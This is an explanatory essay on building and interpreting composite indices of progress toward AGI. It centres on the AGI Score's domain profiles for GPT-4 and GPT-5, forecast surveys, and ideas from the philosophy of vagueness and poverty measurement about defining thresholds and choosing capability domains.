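# Indices that measure progress toward a threshold: how to build, weight and validate them

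## What an index of progress toward a threshold measures

A progress-to-threshold index is a composite measure of how far existing systems have come toward a threshold such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human mental ability, although people who use the term disagree about what exactly would count. The index's builders pick several areas of capability, score a system in each, combine the scores, and report the result as a share of the distance from the baseline (0) to the threshold (1). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) presents such an index for AGI. It scores OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%, where 100% is AGI.

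Saying that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI is incomplete without a unit, such as effort or time. A hiker at half the height of a mountain may have used most of the day and still have most of the effort left. Many readers will nonetheless interpret the score this way, and *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), written by one of the framework's co-authors and a colleague, similarly says that the framework "finds GPT-5 roughly halfway to AGI".

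### The formula and the choices behind it

The calculation itself is short:

*share closed = (current value − baseline) / (threshold − baseline)*

The AGI Score, an index by Hendrycks and colleagues, has a baseline of 0 points and a threshold of 100. GPT-5 scores 57, so its share closed is (57 − 0) / (100 − 0), or 57%. Because the score and the share are the same number, it is easy to forget that the share depends on the baseline as much as on the threshold. If the baseline is instead GPT-4's 27 points, GPT-5 has closed (57 − 27) / (100 − 27), or about 41%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures progress from a system that earns no points, and the second from where OpenAI's models stood in 2023.

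Development statisticians used this form of index long before anyone applied it to AI. The United Nations Development Programme sets the end points of its Human Development Index by convention. A life expectancy of 20 years counts as 0 and one of 85 years as 1, so a country with a life expectancy of 70 has covered 50/65 of the distance, or about 77%. The World Bank, in the "distance to frontier" scores of its former *Doing Business* reports, took the end points from its own data, using the best performance any economy had shown on an indicator as the top and the worst, or close to the worst, as the bottom. A record performance in one country could therefore raise the World Bank's frontier and lower every other country's score, whereas one country's performance does not affect another's score on the Human Development Index. The AGI Score is closer to the United Nations model, since its top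 end is a human standard that does not change when AI systems improve.

A statistical office can report life expectancy, but for AI an index-maker has to construct the current value through a series of decisions. The index-maker first states the threshold, then chooses the domains, which are the capability areas that receive separate scores. Next comes normalisation, the conversion of raw results in different units to a common scale. The index-maker then gives each domain a weight and chooses an aggregation rule, the formula that turns the weighted scores into one number. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers much the same steps and adds checks of how robust the result is to these choices and how the index relates to other variables.

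The handbook deals with indices that compare and rank countries, and a ranking does not need a threshold. Some composite measures of AI do not need one either. On the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, scores about 162. The later model is ahead by about 12 points, but no score on the scale is a threshold, so nobody can say what share of the way GPT-5 has come without first adding an end point.

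### The AGI Score and its two profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over a century using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the few underlying abilities behind people's scores on many tests. The theory arranges abilities in levels, with broad ones such as visual processing above narrow ones such as spatial scanning. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

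Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities. They give each domain 10 of the 100 points to favour breadth, and describe this weighting as one of many possible. A system's profile is the list of its ten domain scores, which sum to its overall score.

| Domain (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
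| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding documents, composing and correcting text | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adapting to unstated rules | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in active attention | 2 | 4 | 2 |
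| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds, speech recognition, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
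| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **30** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrow abilities, and the scores for these are often more informative than the domain score. GPT-5's 4 points for memory retrieval all come from fluency, in tasks such as listing uses for a pencil; it earned none of the 4 points available for avoiding hallucinations (confidently inventing facts). Its 6 points for hearing are full marks for transcribing speech and 2 of 3 for the quality of its voice, with nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or telling apart the sounds within words. The speed domain has ten one-point tests, and both models passed the same three: reading, writing and simple arithmetic. Both scored 0 on every test of long-term memory storage, such as remembering the name of a person the user introduced yesterday or the plot of a film from last weekend.

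The framework is a collection of task descriptions with examples, not a dataset that a program can run. People grade the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may publish different totals and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. Published totals already differ slightly. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which criticises the index's use of an arithmetic mean, quotes GPT-5's total as 58%, one point more than the sum of the ten scores in the table.

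A score of 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten domains, which is much more than a college degree guarantees. It doesn't cover motor skills or the sense of touch, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. The illustrative tasks are in English. The threshold is "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so the score does not directly predict how much work firms will automate.

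Indices based on the same theory can differ. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that, like the AGI Score, draws on CHC theory and runs from 0 to 1, but has only five domains. Half the weight goes to the average of four cognitive abilities (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning) and the other half to sensorimotor ability. A system with perfect marks in the four cognitive domains and no way to move or touch anything would score 0.5 on that measure, but lacking a body would not lower its AGI Score.

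So the psychological theory fixes part of the index, and the index-maker decides the rest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, gives definitions of this psychometric type only a partial mark for stability for this reason. Their proponents can't rewrite CHC theory to suit a verdict, which anchors the threshold, but they decide how to adapt human tests to machines, what memory and input conditions to allow, and how to weight and combine the domains. That division seems fair, and critics can use it to identify which choices to examine.

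The 57% is an old figure, for GPT-5, a model released in August 2025, answering in its "Auto" mode. As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers who need a machine profile still use these scores. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), for example, took theirs from the same table in September 2026 for *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. The AI Dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, may have newer scores. According to *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, in which the center announced the dashboard in late 2025, it tracks the whole industry's progress toward AGI by this definition.

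Claims about AGI have moved faster than the official scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day look back on the model as the point at which AGI was created. Live Science's report on the launch, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, also includes a caution from the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently systems learn new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments, that a near-perfect score on the test does not prove AGI. The GPT-5 profile is useful as data for a worked example, but it does not measure Astra.

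### Three readings of "57% of the way"

The formula supports only the conclusion that GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 available points. Those points don't all represent the same amount of ability. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse is worth 1 point, and all of calculus is worth 2. Two systems with 57 points could also have very different abilities. GPT-5 has full marks in two domains and zero in a third, while another system could score between 5 and 6 in every domain.

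The essay by Khoja and Hiscott gives good reason to doubt that GPT-5's score of 57% means researchers have done 57% of the work, even though its headline claim is that we are "already halfway". They sort possible advances by size: business-as-usual engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. They estimate that ordinary engineering can probably supply every missing capability except long-term memory storage, which needs a breakthrough. On that estimate, 33 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacks will come from ordinary engineering, and the other 10 depend on something nobody has yet worked out. If they are right, a point of memory storage and a point of hearing take quite different amounts of work, so the percentage of points scored can't be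 read as the percentage of work done.

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 supports the same conclusion. Of the 30 points gained, 10 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, and 13 from mathematics and reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott name image support, audio support, mathematical skill and a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in) as the main improvements. OpenAI's researchers surely worked on memory as well, but the score doesn't reflect any such work, because the storage domain stayed at 0. A domain can need a great deal of research before its score rises, and the index doesn't show that research until then.

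The remaining reading, that 57% of the wait is over, requires a starting date, which the index doesn't have. Its baseline of 0 points describes a system and doesn't correspond to any year. If the wait began in 1956, with the Dartmouth workshop from which AI researchers usually date their field, 69 years had passed by the release of GPT-5. If those were 57% of the total, AGI would arrive around 2077. If the wait began with the Transformer in 2017, the same calculation gives 2031. Neither date deserves any credence, because the 46-year difference between them comes entirely from the arbitrary choice of starting point.

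Hendrycks and colleagues list the barriers that remain, such as hallucinations, continual learning and spatial memory, and conclude from them that a score of 100% was unlikely within the following year. They could have reached this conclusion about timing without calculating a total score.

### Where other percentages come from

The AGI Score is a scored battery, an index made by giving a system tasks, marking the results and combining the marks by a stated rule. People also produce percentages of progress toward AGI by quite different methods, but the numbers look the same.

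One method is to ask experts. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, has asked AI researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. Each expert relies on their own unstated threshold and sense of distance, and the survey averages over both. The answers can reflect things no test covers, such as how hard the remaining problems feel to the people working on them. They can't show which ability is missing unless the survey has separate questions about each ability.

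A single person's estimate has even less structure. In spring 2026 Brockman said that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reports this remark alongside the view of a cognitive scientist who thinks the field is nowhere close. The figure rests on Brockman's personal definition of AGI, as The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) pointed out. Brockman gave no battery of tests and no list of what made up the missing 20 or 30%.

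Alan Thompson, a consultant and writer on AI, has for years published a percentage for progress toward AGI on a page called *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*. His threshold is a machine that performs at the level of a median human, including the ability to act in the physical world. He ties each percentage to a news item. He raised the figure from 96% to 97% after an announcement about robots in January 2026, left it there after several more by June, and raised it to 98% in July for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a set of models for controlling humanoid robots. Thompson notes that the new system screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts, and that one of his milestones, assembling IKEA furniture, therefore remains open. His reasons are public and quite detailed, but there is no calculation to check, so a reader who thinks one of the spring announcements also deserved a point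 can only disagree with him.

Readers can dispute the AGI Score one ability at a time. Someone who thinks GPT-5's 57% is too low can run other induction tests, argue that the model should get 3 points out of 4 for induction instead of 2, and publish a score of 58%. The AGI Score also depends on human judgement, since people chose the weights and do the grading, so it differs from Thompson's approach only in degree. The difference is large, though, because each judgement is public and concerns one narrow ability.

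### The case for building one

Hendrycks and colleagues write that AGI acts as a "constantly moving goalpost" because people change what they mean by it as systems master tasks that once seemed to need human intellect, which makes arguments about how far off it is unproductive. A written threshold with tasks attached keeps the meaning from shifting in this way. They also expect a list of task descriptions to outlast a fixed set of test questions, since companies can train on the questions, and graders can always swap in better tests. But swapping tests makes the threshold less fixed, because part of the difference between two scores may then come from the tests.

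They also want gaps to be visible, and the profile shows these better than the total. Khoja and Hiscott advise readers judging how close AGI is to look at where models fall short and ignore the areas where they excel. The gap in long-term memory storage is obvious in the table above but can't be seen from the total of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the aggregate score "could be misleading" and recommend reporting the profile with it. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia and be far less capable than its total suggests.

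A scored threshold also lets forecasters give probabilities for the same event. Khoja and Hiscott start from a disagreement in October 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away, while Jack Clark of Anthropic expected AI to outdo Nobel laureates in many fields by the end of 2026 or 2027. The two may not have been talking about the same thing. Khoja gives a 50% chance that some company will publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott add that their definition may not match what others have in mind, so a score of 96% in 2028 would settle Khoja's forecast but would not show that Karpathy had been wrong. In a later note on the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident of the same two dates. Because the threshold is in writing, readers can tell that he was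 still talking about the same event.

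## Defining the threshold

Khoja's forecasts are for a score above 95%, although the paper he co-wrote puts AGI at 100%. The difference is small for GPT-5, whose score of 57 is 57% of the way to 100 and 60% of the way to 95. But an index-maker has to pick one, because a score can't be converted into a share of the way to AGI without a fixed end point. The two figures are unusually close because both refer to the same written framework. People who use the word AGI without such a framework may have end points in mind that are much further apart.

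### Why the word AGI has no exact end point

Researchers who measure poverty have the same difficulty. They need a line to count the people below it, and the word "poor" doesn't supply one. Qizilbash (2006), in *Philosophical Accounts of Vagueness, Fuzzy Poverty Measures and Multidimensionality*, argues that "poor" has the three marks of a vague term: some people are neither clearly poor nor clearly not, no exact income separates the poor from everybody else, and the word gives rise to the sorites paradox. In this paradox, a single penny can't lift anyone out of poverty, so a poor person who receives one penny after another should stay poor forever, yet with enough pennies she is rich.

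The term "AGI" is vague in the same way. If a system that matches a well-educated adult in everything began to get one more answer in a million wrong, nobody would stop calling it AGI. After enough such steps, the system would get nothing right and plainly wouldn't be AGI, but nobody could point to the step at which it stopped being so.

Qizilbash argues that "poor" is vague in two ways. Vertical vagueness is about how badly off a person must be in a dimension, such as health, to count as poor, while horizontal vagueness is about which dimensions count. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult is vague in both ways, because it leaves open how proficient an AI system must be and at what.

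Many well-educated adults have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat, and they would lose points on the AGI Score for it. Most would probably score below 100%. Because their proficiency is the standard, a threshold of 95%, or arguably even 80%, fits the definition's wording at least as well as a threshold of 100%.

Qizilbash illustrates versatility with a man called Jim, who has a decent income but can't read or write and has a debilitating disease. It is unclear whether to call him poor, even though his income, education and health are each clear. GPT-5's profile is similar, with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. Two graders could agree on all ten scores but disagree about how to judge the profile as a whole, or about whether to add an eleventh domain for movement and touch. The economist Enrica Chiappero-Martinetti has questioned whether this is vagueness, and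 suggests that poverty may simply be complex. Qizilbash replies that many accounts of poverty rely on the idea of a "basic" need, and that no sharp line separates basic needs from the rest. There also seems to be no sharp line between "core" cognitive abilities and other abilities.

Ambiguity is a separate, easier problem. "Child" can mean somebody's son or daughter of any age, or it can mean a young person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that a speaker can remove an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, but can't remove vagueness that way, because "young person" still leaves open the age at which childhood ends. Hendrycks and colleagues remove an ambiguity by saying they mean human-level AI, not economy-level AI. If one person in an argument about AGI means mental abilities and the other means jobs, they can stop arguing once they notice. If both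 mean mental abilities, they may still disagree about how much ability is enough for AGI.

The meaning also shifts over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), AGI first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged behind computing, most people in the field narrowed the term to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. Those changes lowered the threshold, whereas the shifts that Hendrycks and colleagues complain about raise it.

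A share can't be compared across years if its threshold moves. GPT-4 scored 27 points in 2023. If people had raised the threshold for AGI from 100 points to 211 by the time GPT-5 came out, GPT-5's 57 points would also have been 27% of the way (our calculation), and the share would show no progress.

### How far the wording moves forecast dates

The best evidence that definitions matter comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts and randomly varied the wording of the question. Some forecast when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave either probabilities for particular years or years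 for particular probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks (1,714 responses) and in 2116 for all occupations (774 responses).

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every occupation, and a consistent forecaster would never put the occupations later. Part of the 69-year gap must therefore come from how people respond to the wording rather than from a real difference between the thresholds. Perhaps "all occupations" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers, while "every task" makes them think of something on a screen. For an index-maker, this means that a seemingly harmless change of wording can move the expected date by decades.

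AI Impacts has since repeated the survey, collecting answers in December 2024 and publishing them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The gap has shrunk from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 and then 56, but the researchers say they don't know why it is still so large.

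Definitions can also change when other papers cite them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the same gap as an example of framing effects, but it describes the question with the earlier date as being about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a far lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a reader of the review would take 2047 as the forecast for a much easier event than the one the researchers meant.

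The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the views of a standing panel, gives a more detailed definition. It counts a commercially available system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, the system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting).

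A footnote in the same article defines the threshold differently, requiring a system to exceed the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a good deal harder than outperforming nine professionals in ten. The panelists are also forecasting a vote among themselves. The vote makes it clear when the event has happened, although the voters' standards could drift before then.

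The forecasting site Metaculus deals with the problem by running two questions, one on a "weakly general" system and one on a general system with harder criteria, which include assembling a model car. Individual forecasters also use their own definitions. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI smart enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034.

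| Threshold | Forecast from | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Score above 95% | Khoja | 2028 |
| Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Astral Codex Ten | 2034 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | AI Impacts, 2023 survey | 2047 |
| The same | December 2024 survey, in Portfolio | 2042 |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
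| All occupations fully automatable | AI Impacts, 2023 survey | 2116 |
| The same | December 2024 survey, in Portfolio | 2098 |

The dates in the table differ partly because the definitions differ, and partly because the forecasters are different people who answered in different years. Only the random assignment by AI Impacts isolates the effect of wording. But a reader who saw just the dates, each under the heading "AGI", might greatly overestimate how much these forecasters disagreed about the speed of AI progress.

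Giving everyone the same definition helps only if the definition is fairly precise. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and another 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The sample is small, but the researchers disagreed about whether AGI already exists even though they were given the same definition, and the terms "a wide range" and "well-trained" are vague enough to allow that.

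### Stipulating a precise threshold

The simplest response is to stipulate a line. Strictly speaking, a person who does this with a vague word replaces it with a new word that sounds the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking whether a two-headed man who loses one head has been decapitated. Stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head" answers the question only for the new word. Nobody can show that a stipulated line is true or false, but the encyclopedia suggests judging it by its simplicity, its fit with existing usage and its fruitfulness.

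The AGI Score's threshold of 100% is simple, since a system needs every point, but it fits less well with how people use the term "general intelligence". A threshold that matches usage should fall among the borderline cases and classify the clear ones correctly. If most well-educated adults would score below 100%, this threshold excludes the people whose intelligence is the model for general intelligence. Khoja's 95% reduces this problem slightly but is somewhat less simple, because nothing in the framework singles out 95%.

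A stipulated threshold is most useful in forecasting. Two people who forecast the same stipulated event can compare their probabilities and eventually learn who was closer, even if neither accepts it as a definition of AGI. Astral Codex Ten, for instance, separately forecasts the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, with a 50% chance that this takes less than ten years. A reader who reserves the word AGI for the later event can still use the forecast.

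This reply is convincing for forecasts but less so for the share. Saying that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to a score of 100 only repeats its score. The figure is interesting because of the word AGI, which readers understand in their own way, and a headline will have room for the word but not the definition. An index-maker who admits to departing from ordinary usage no longer has to defend the exact cut-off, but also can't rely on the importance that AGI has in its ordinary meaning. Two different stipulations can also each be precise without being comparable. The forecasts of 2028 and 2034 in the table don't contradict each other, because they are about different events.

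### Claiming only what holds on every admissible threshold

An index-maker can keep all the reasonable thresholds instead of choosing one. The philosopher Kit Fine developed this idea in 1975 as supervaluationism. A way of making a vague term precise is admissible if, roughly, it makes sense as a reading of the term. A statement is "super-true" if it is true on every admissible reading. For example, it is super-true that a two-metre man is tall, because no sensible cut-off excludes him. A man of 1.8 metres counts as tall on only some cut-offs, so it is not super-true that he is tall.

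Suppose, for illustration, that the admissible thresholds for AGI run from 80 to 125 points on the AGI Score's scale. The lower end reflects definitions of AGI that allow some weak spots, as most people would in an educated adult. The upper end reflects definitions that also require abilities outside the ten domains, such as manual skills worth another 25 points, of which GPT-5 earns none. We calculated the figures that follow ourselves.

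| Threshold | Share closed by GPT-5 | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 71% | 23 |
| 100 | 57% | 43 |
| 125 | 46% | 68 |

It is safe to say that GPT-5 has closed more than 45% of the distance, because this is true for every threshold in the range, but "more than half" is false if the threshold is 114 points or higher. The number of points still missing varies much more than the share closed, nearly threefold across the range, so it is hard to tell how much work remains.

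Comparisons between systems depend less on where the threshold is set. GPT-5 is about 2.1 times as far from zero as GPT-4 (57/27), and this ratio is the same for every threshold because the threshold cancels out. The ordering of the two systems is more robust still. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it is at least as far along whichever domains are included and however they are weighted.

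When people disagree about which abilities count, a range of thresholds for the total understates the uncertainty, because dropping a domain changes the score as well as the threshold. A threshold of 80 could also come from removing two domains. Without memory storage and speed, GPT-5 has 54 of 80 points, or 68%. Without mathematics and reading and writing, the two domains in which it has full marks, it has 37 of 80, or 46%, though few people would propose removing those two.

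Supervaluation therefore rescues the scale only in part. It gives an interval, some safe lower bounds and many comparisons, but not a single share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* describes a consequence that many philosophers find hard to accept. Every admissible reading has an exact cut-off, so it is true that one exists, yet nobody can truly say that it lies at any particular point. Likewise, GPT-5 has closed some exact share of the distance on every reading, but no single figure is correct on all of them.

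Averaging GPT-5's share across the thresholds from 80 to 125 gives a single number but conceals a spread of 25 percentage points. If every threshold in that range were equally likely, the average would be 56.5%, close to the original 57%. Averaging would make good sense if, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues, a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know. The range would then express ignorance, like a margin of error. Qizilbash objects to this view because no further information seems enough to establish where "tall" or "poor" begins. Likewise, a researcher who knew every fact about GPT-5 and about human beings would still not find an exact threshold for AGI, such as 97 points, among those facts.

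In some versions of supervaluationism, a statement is truer the more admissible readings it holds on. "More than half" holds for thresholds from 80 to 114, which is 76% of the range. Spacing the readings evenly by the resulting share instead of by the threshold raises the figure to 83%, and the meaning of AGI gives no reason to prefer either way of counting.

In *Core Poverty, Vagueness and Adaptation*, Clark and Qizilbash (2007) tried to find the range for "poor" by asking ordinary people. In 2001, interviewers asked 941 adults in three South African communities which things a person can't manage without, and what level of each a person needs to get by. Clark and Qizilbash then looked for core dimensions, which belong to every admissible reading of poverty, by checking which items nearly everybody endorsed.

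"Nearly everybody" needed its own cutoff, since no item had the support of even 99% of respondents. With a 95% rule, twelve items qualified, including clean water, health, jobs and religion, and with a 90% rule virtually the whole list did. The minimum levels were just as sensitive to the choice of cutoff. If support from 5% of respondents made a level admissible, only people with no schooling at all were definitely poor in education. If 1% was enough, almost every level became admissible and almost nobody was definitely poor in any dimension. Clark and Qizilbash preferred the 95% and 5% rules because these gave the most plausible results, but they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

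An index-maker who puts similar questions to AI researchers should expect the same trouble, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The word "admissible" is itself vague, so the edges of the range are no sharper than the original threshold. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, counts this as a failure of supervaluationism. It is less damaging for an index. Moving the upper end from 125 to 130 points lowers the safe claim from 45% to 43%, a small change compared with the 12-percentage-point gap between 45% and an outright claim of 57%.

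The poverty framework also allows a firm negative verdict without a total score. Clark and Qizilbash count a person as definitely poor if she is at or below the lowest admissible level in a single core dimension, so someone who is starving is poor even if she lives in a good house. Similarly, if every reasonable definition of AGI requires some ability to store new memories, GPT-5's zero in that domain is enough to show that it isn't AGI, wherever the threshold for the total is set.

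### Treating AGI as a matter of degree

It may be a mistake to look for a sharp boundary. In fuzzy set theory, membership of a set comes in degrees from 0 to 1, and economists have used this to measure poverty since about 1990. In the simplest version, by Andrea Cerioli and Sergio Zani, a person below some low income has a membership of 1 (definitely poor), and a person above some higher income has a membership of 0 (definitely not poor). Between the two incomes, membership falls in a straight line.

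The degree to which a system is AGI and the share closed both run from 0 to 1 and have formulas of the same form, but they measure different things. If a system with 80 points or fewer is definitely not AGI and one with 125 or more definitely is, a system with 100 points is AGI to degree (100 − 80) / (125 − 80), or 0.44. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score below 80, so both are AGI to degree 0, which doesn't reflect the 30 points of progress between them. GPT-5 would get 0.57 only if the scale ran from 0 to 100 points. But then any system with a single point would be AGI to some extent, and a pocket calculator might be 1% AGI because it does simple arithmetic quickly.

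Qizilbash warns poverty researchers against a closely related mistake, which is to confuse the depth of poverty with fuzzy membership. Depth is how far a person falls below a poverty line, so the line has to be fixed before depth can be measured. Fuzzy membership describes how close a person comes to being definitely poor when the line is not fixed. The share closed is a measure of distance, like depth, so it needs a fixed end point, and degrees of membership can't replace one.

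Treating truth as a matter of degree raises its own problems. If John and Jim are both very tall and John is slightly taller, "John is tall" is no truer than "Jim is tall". The philosopher Rosanna Keefe has argued that people believe in measurable degrees of truth because they can measure a related quantity, such as height, and so it seems that the truth of "Jack is tall" must be measurable too. Similarly, GPT-5's ability can have a score without "GPT-5 is AGI" being 57% true. Keefe also doubts that degrees of truth are always comparable when a term has several dimensions. For example, there may be no answer to whether "is AGI" is truer of a system with excellent mathematics and no memory or of one with a good memory and poor mathematics. Qizilbash suggests that if such degrees can't be compared, it may be best to use fuzzy measures within single dimensions and not combine them.

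The end points are also a problem. Bruno Cheli and Achille Lemmi thought Cerioli and Zani's two incomes were arbitrary, and in 1995 they proposed taking both ends from the data, so that only the worst-off people in a sample are definitely poor and only the best-off are definitely not. Clark and Qizilbash object that in some places even the worst-off group may have enough to eat. For AI the result would be more absurd, because the method would automatically class the best model in any year as definitely AGI.

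Critics add that a theory with infinitely many degrees replaces one artificially sharp line with infinitely many. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* quotes the philosopher Mark Sainsbury's remark that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". It also gives the reply that one, two or three straight lines are a bad model of a circle, but a polygon with many sides is quite a good one. This is a fair defence of fuzzy logic as a model of how people use words. It doesn't help with measuring progress, because even a perfect model of how far people would agree to call a system "AGI" would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0 if everyone agreed that neither qualifies.

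Qizilbash offers a more useful interpretation, in which a person's degree of membership is the proportion of admissible poverty lines on which that person counts as poor. Similarly, the system with 100 points counts as AGI on 44% of the thresholds from 80 to 125. An index-maker could report this percentage next to the share once systems reach the disputed range. Below that range, the percentage is 0.

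### Levels and gates

The remaining option is to define several stages instead of a single end point. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a five-level scale of autonomy. The lowest level covers narrow systems that need human oversight at every step, and the highest, labelled AGI, covers systems that keep improving themselves across many kinds of test. Chojecki groups batteries of tests into families, such as reasoning, memory or tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst result on any battery. To reach a level, a system must clear a threshold in every family, and still clear it after modest changes to the tests, so a high score in one family can't make up for a failure in another. The paper is theoretical and doesn't set values for the thresholds or grade any system.

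With a gate at 5 of 10 points in every domain, GPT-5 would pass in five domains (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and hearing) and GPT-4 in only two (knowledge, and reading and writing), so neither would reach the level. Any level that requires some memory storage excludes both models, even if the gate is a single point, because both score zero in that domain. As with fuzzy membership, the result doesn't show the 30 points of progress unless the index-maker also publishes the number of gates cleared, which rose from two to five at the 5-point gate.

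Levels also don't measure the distance to the threshold. Reaching level 3 of 4 doesn't mean being 75% of the way there, because the numbers only show the order of the levels, and the last step could be harder than all the earlier ones together. Using levels also means defining more boundaries. Five levels have four boundaries, so ten domains need 40 thresholds, each as open to dispute as the single one they replace.

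However, a gate is easier to discuss than a total. People who disagree about whether AGI lies at 80 or 100 points may well agree that a system that can't remember yesterday's conversation hasn't reached it. A developer or regulator making a yes-or-no decision also needs to know whether a particular ability is present, which a percentage doesn't show. For tracking progress from one model to the next, a score with a fixed, openly stipulated threshold is still more informative, provided its publisher also states which claims would still hold under a different threshold. On the illustrative range, the publisher would report that GPT-5 has covered 57% of the stipulated distance, but claim no more than 45% of the way to AGI.

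## Choosing the capability domains

An index's result depends on which domains it includes, whether the index-maker sets a threshold for the total or a gate for each domain. For example, dropping two of the AGI Score's ten domains can move GPT-5's score well above or below 57%. To decide whether a domain belongs, the index-maker needs a view of how the domains relate to general intelligence. Statisticians distinguish two such views, called reflective and formative models.

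### Symptoms and ingredients

In a reflective model, one underlying ability affects performance in every domain. A fever raises the temperature both under the tongue and in the ear, so a doctor can take either reading. If general intelligence works this way, a system with more of it will tend to do better in every domain. The scores should therefore correlate, and the domains are partly interchangeable. Dropping one makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change what the index measures.

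In a formative model, the domains together make up the construct, the property the index is meant to measure. The Human Development Index combines health, education and income in this way, and an index without health would measure something other than human development. The domains may correlate, but they don't have to. A country can have long life expectancy and poor schools without contradiction, because the two aren't measurements of a single hidden quantity.

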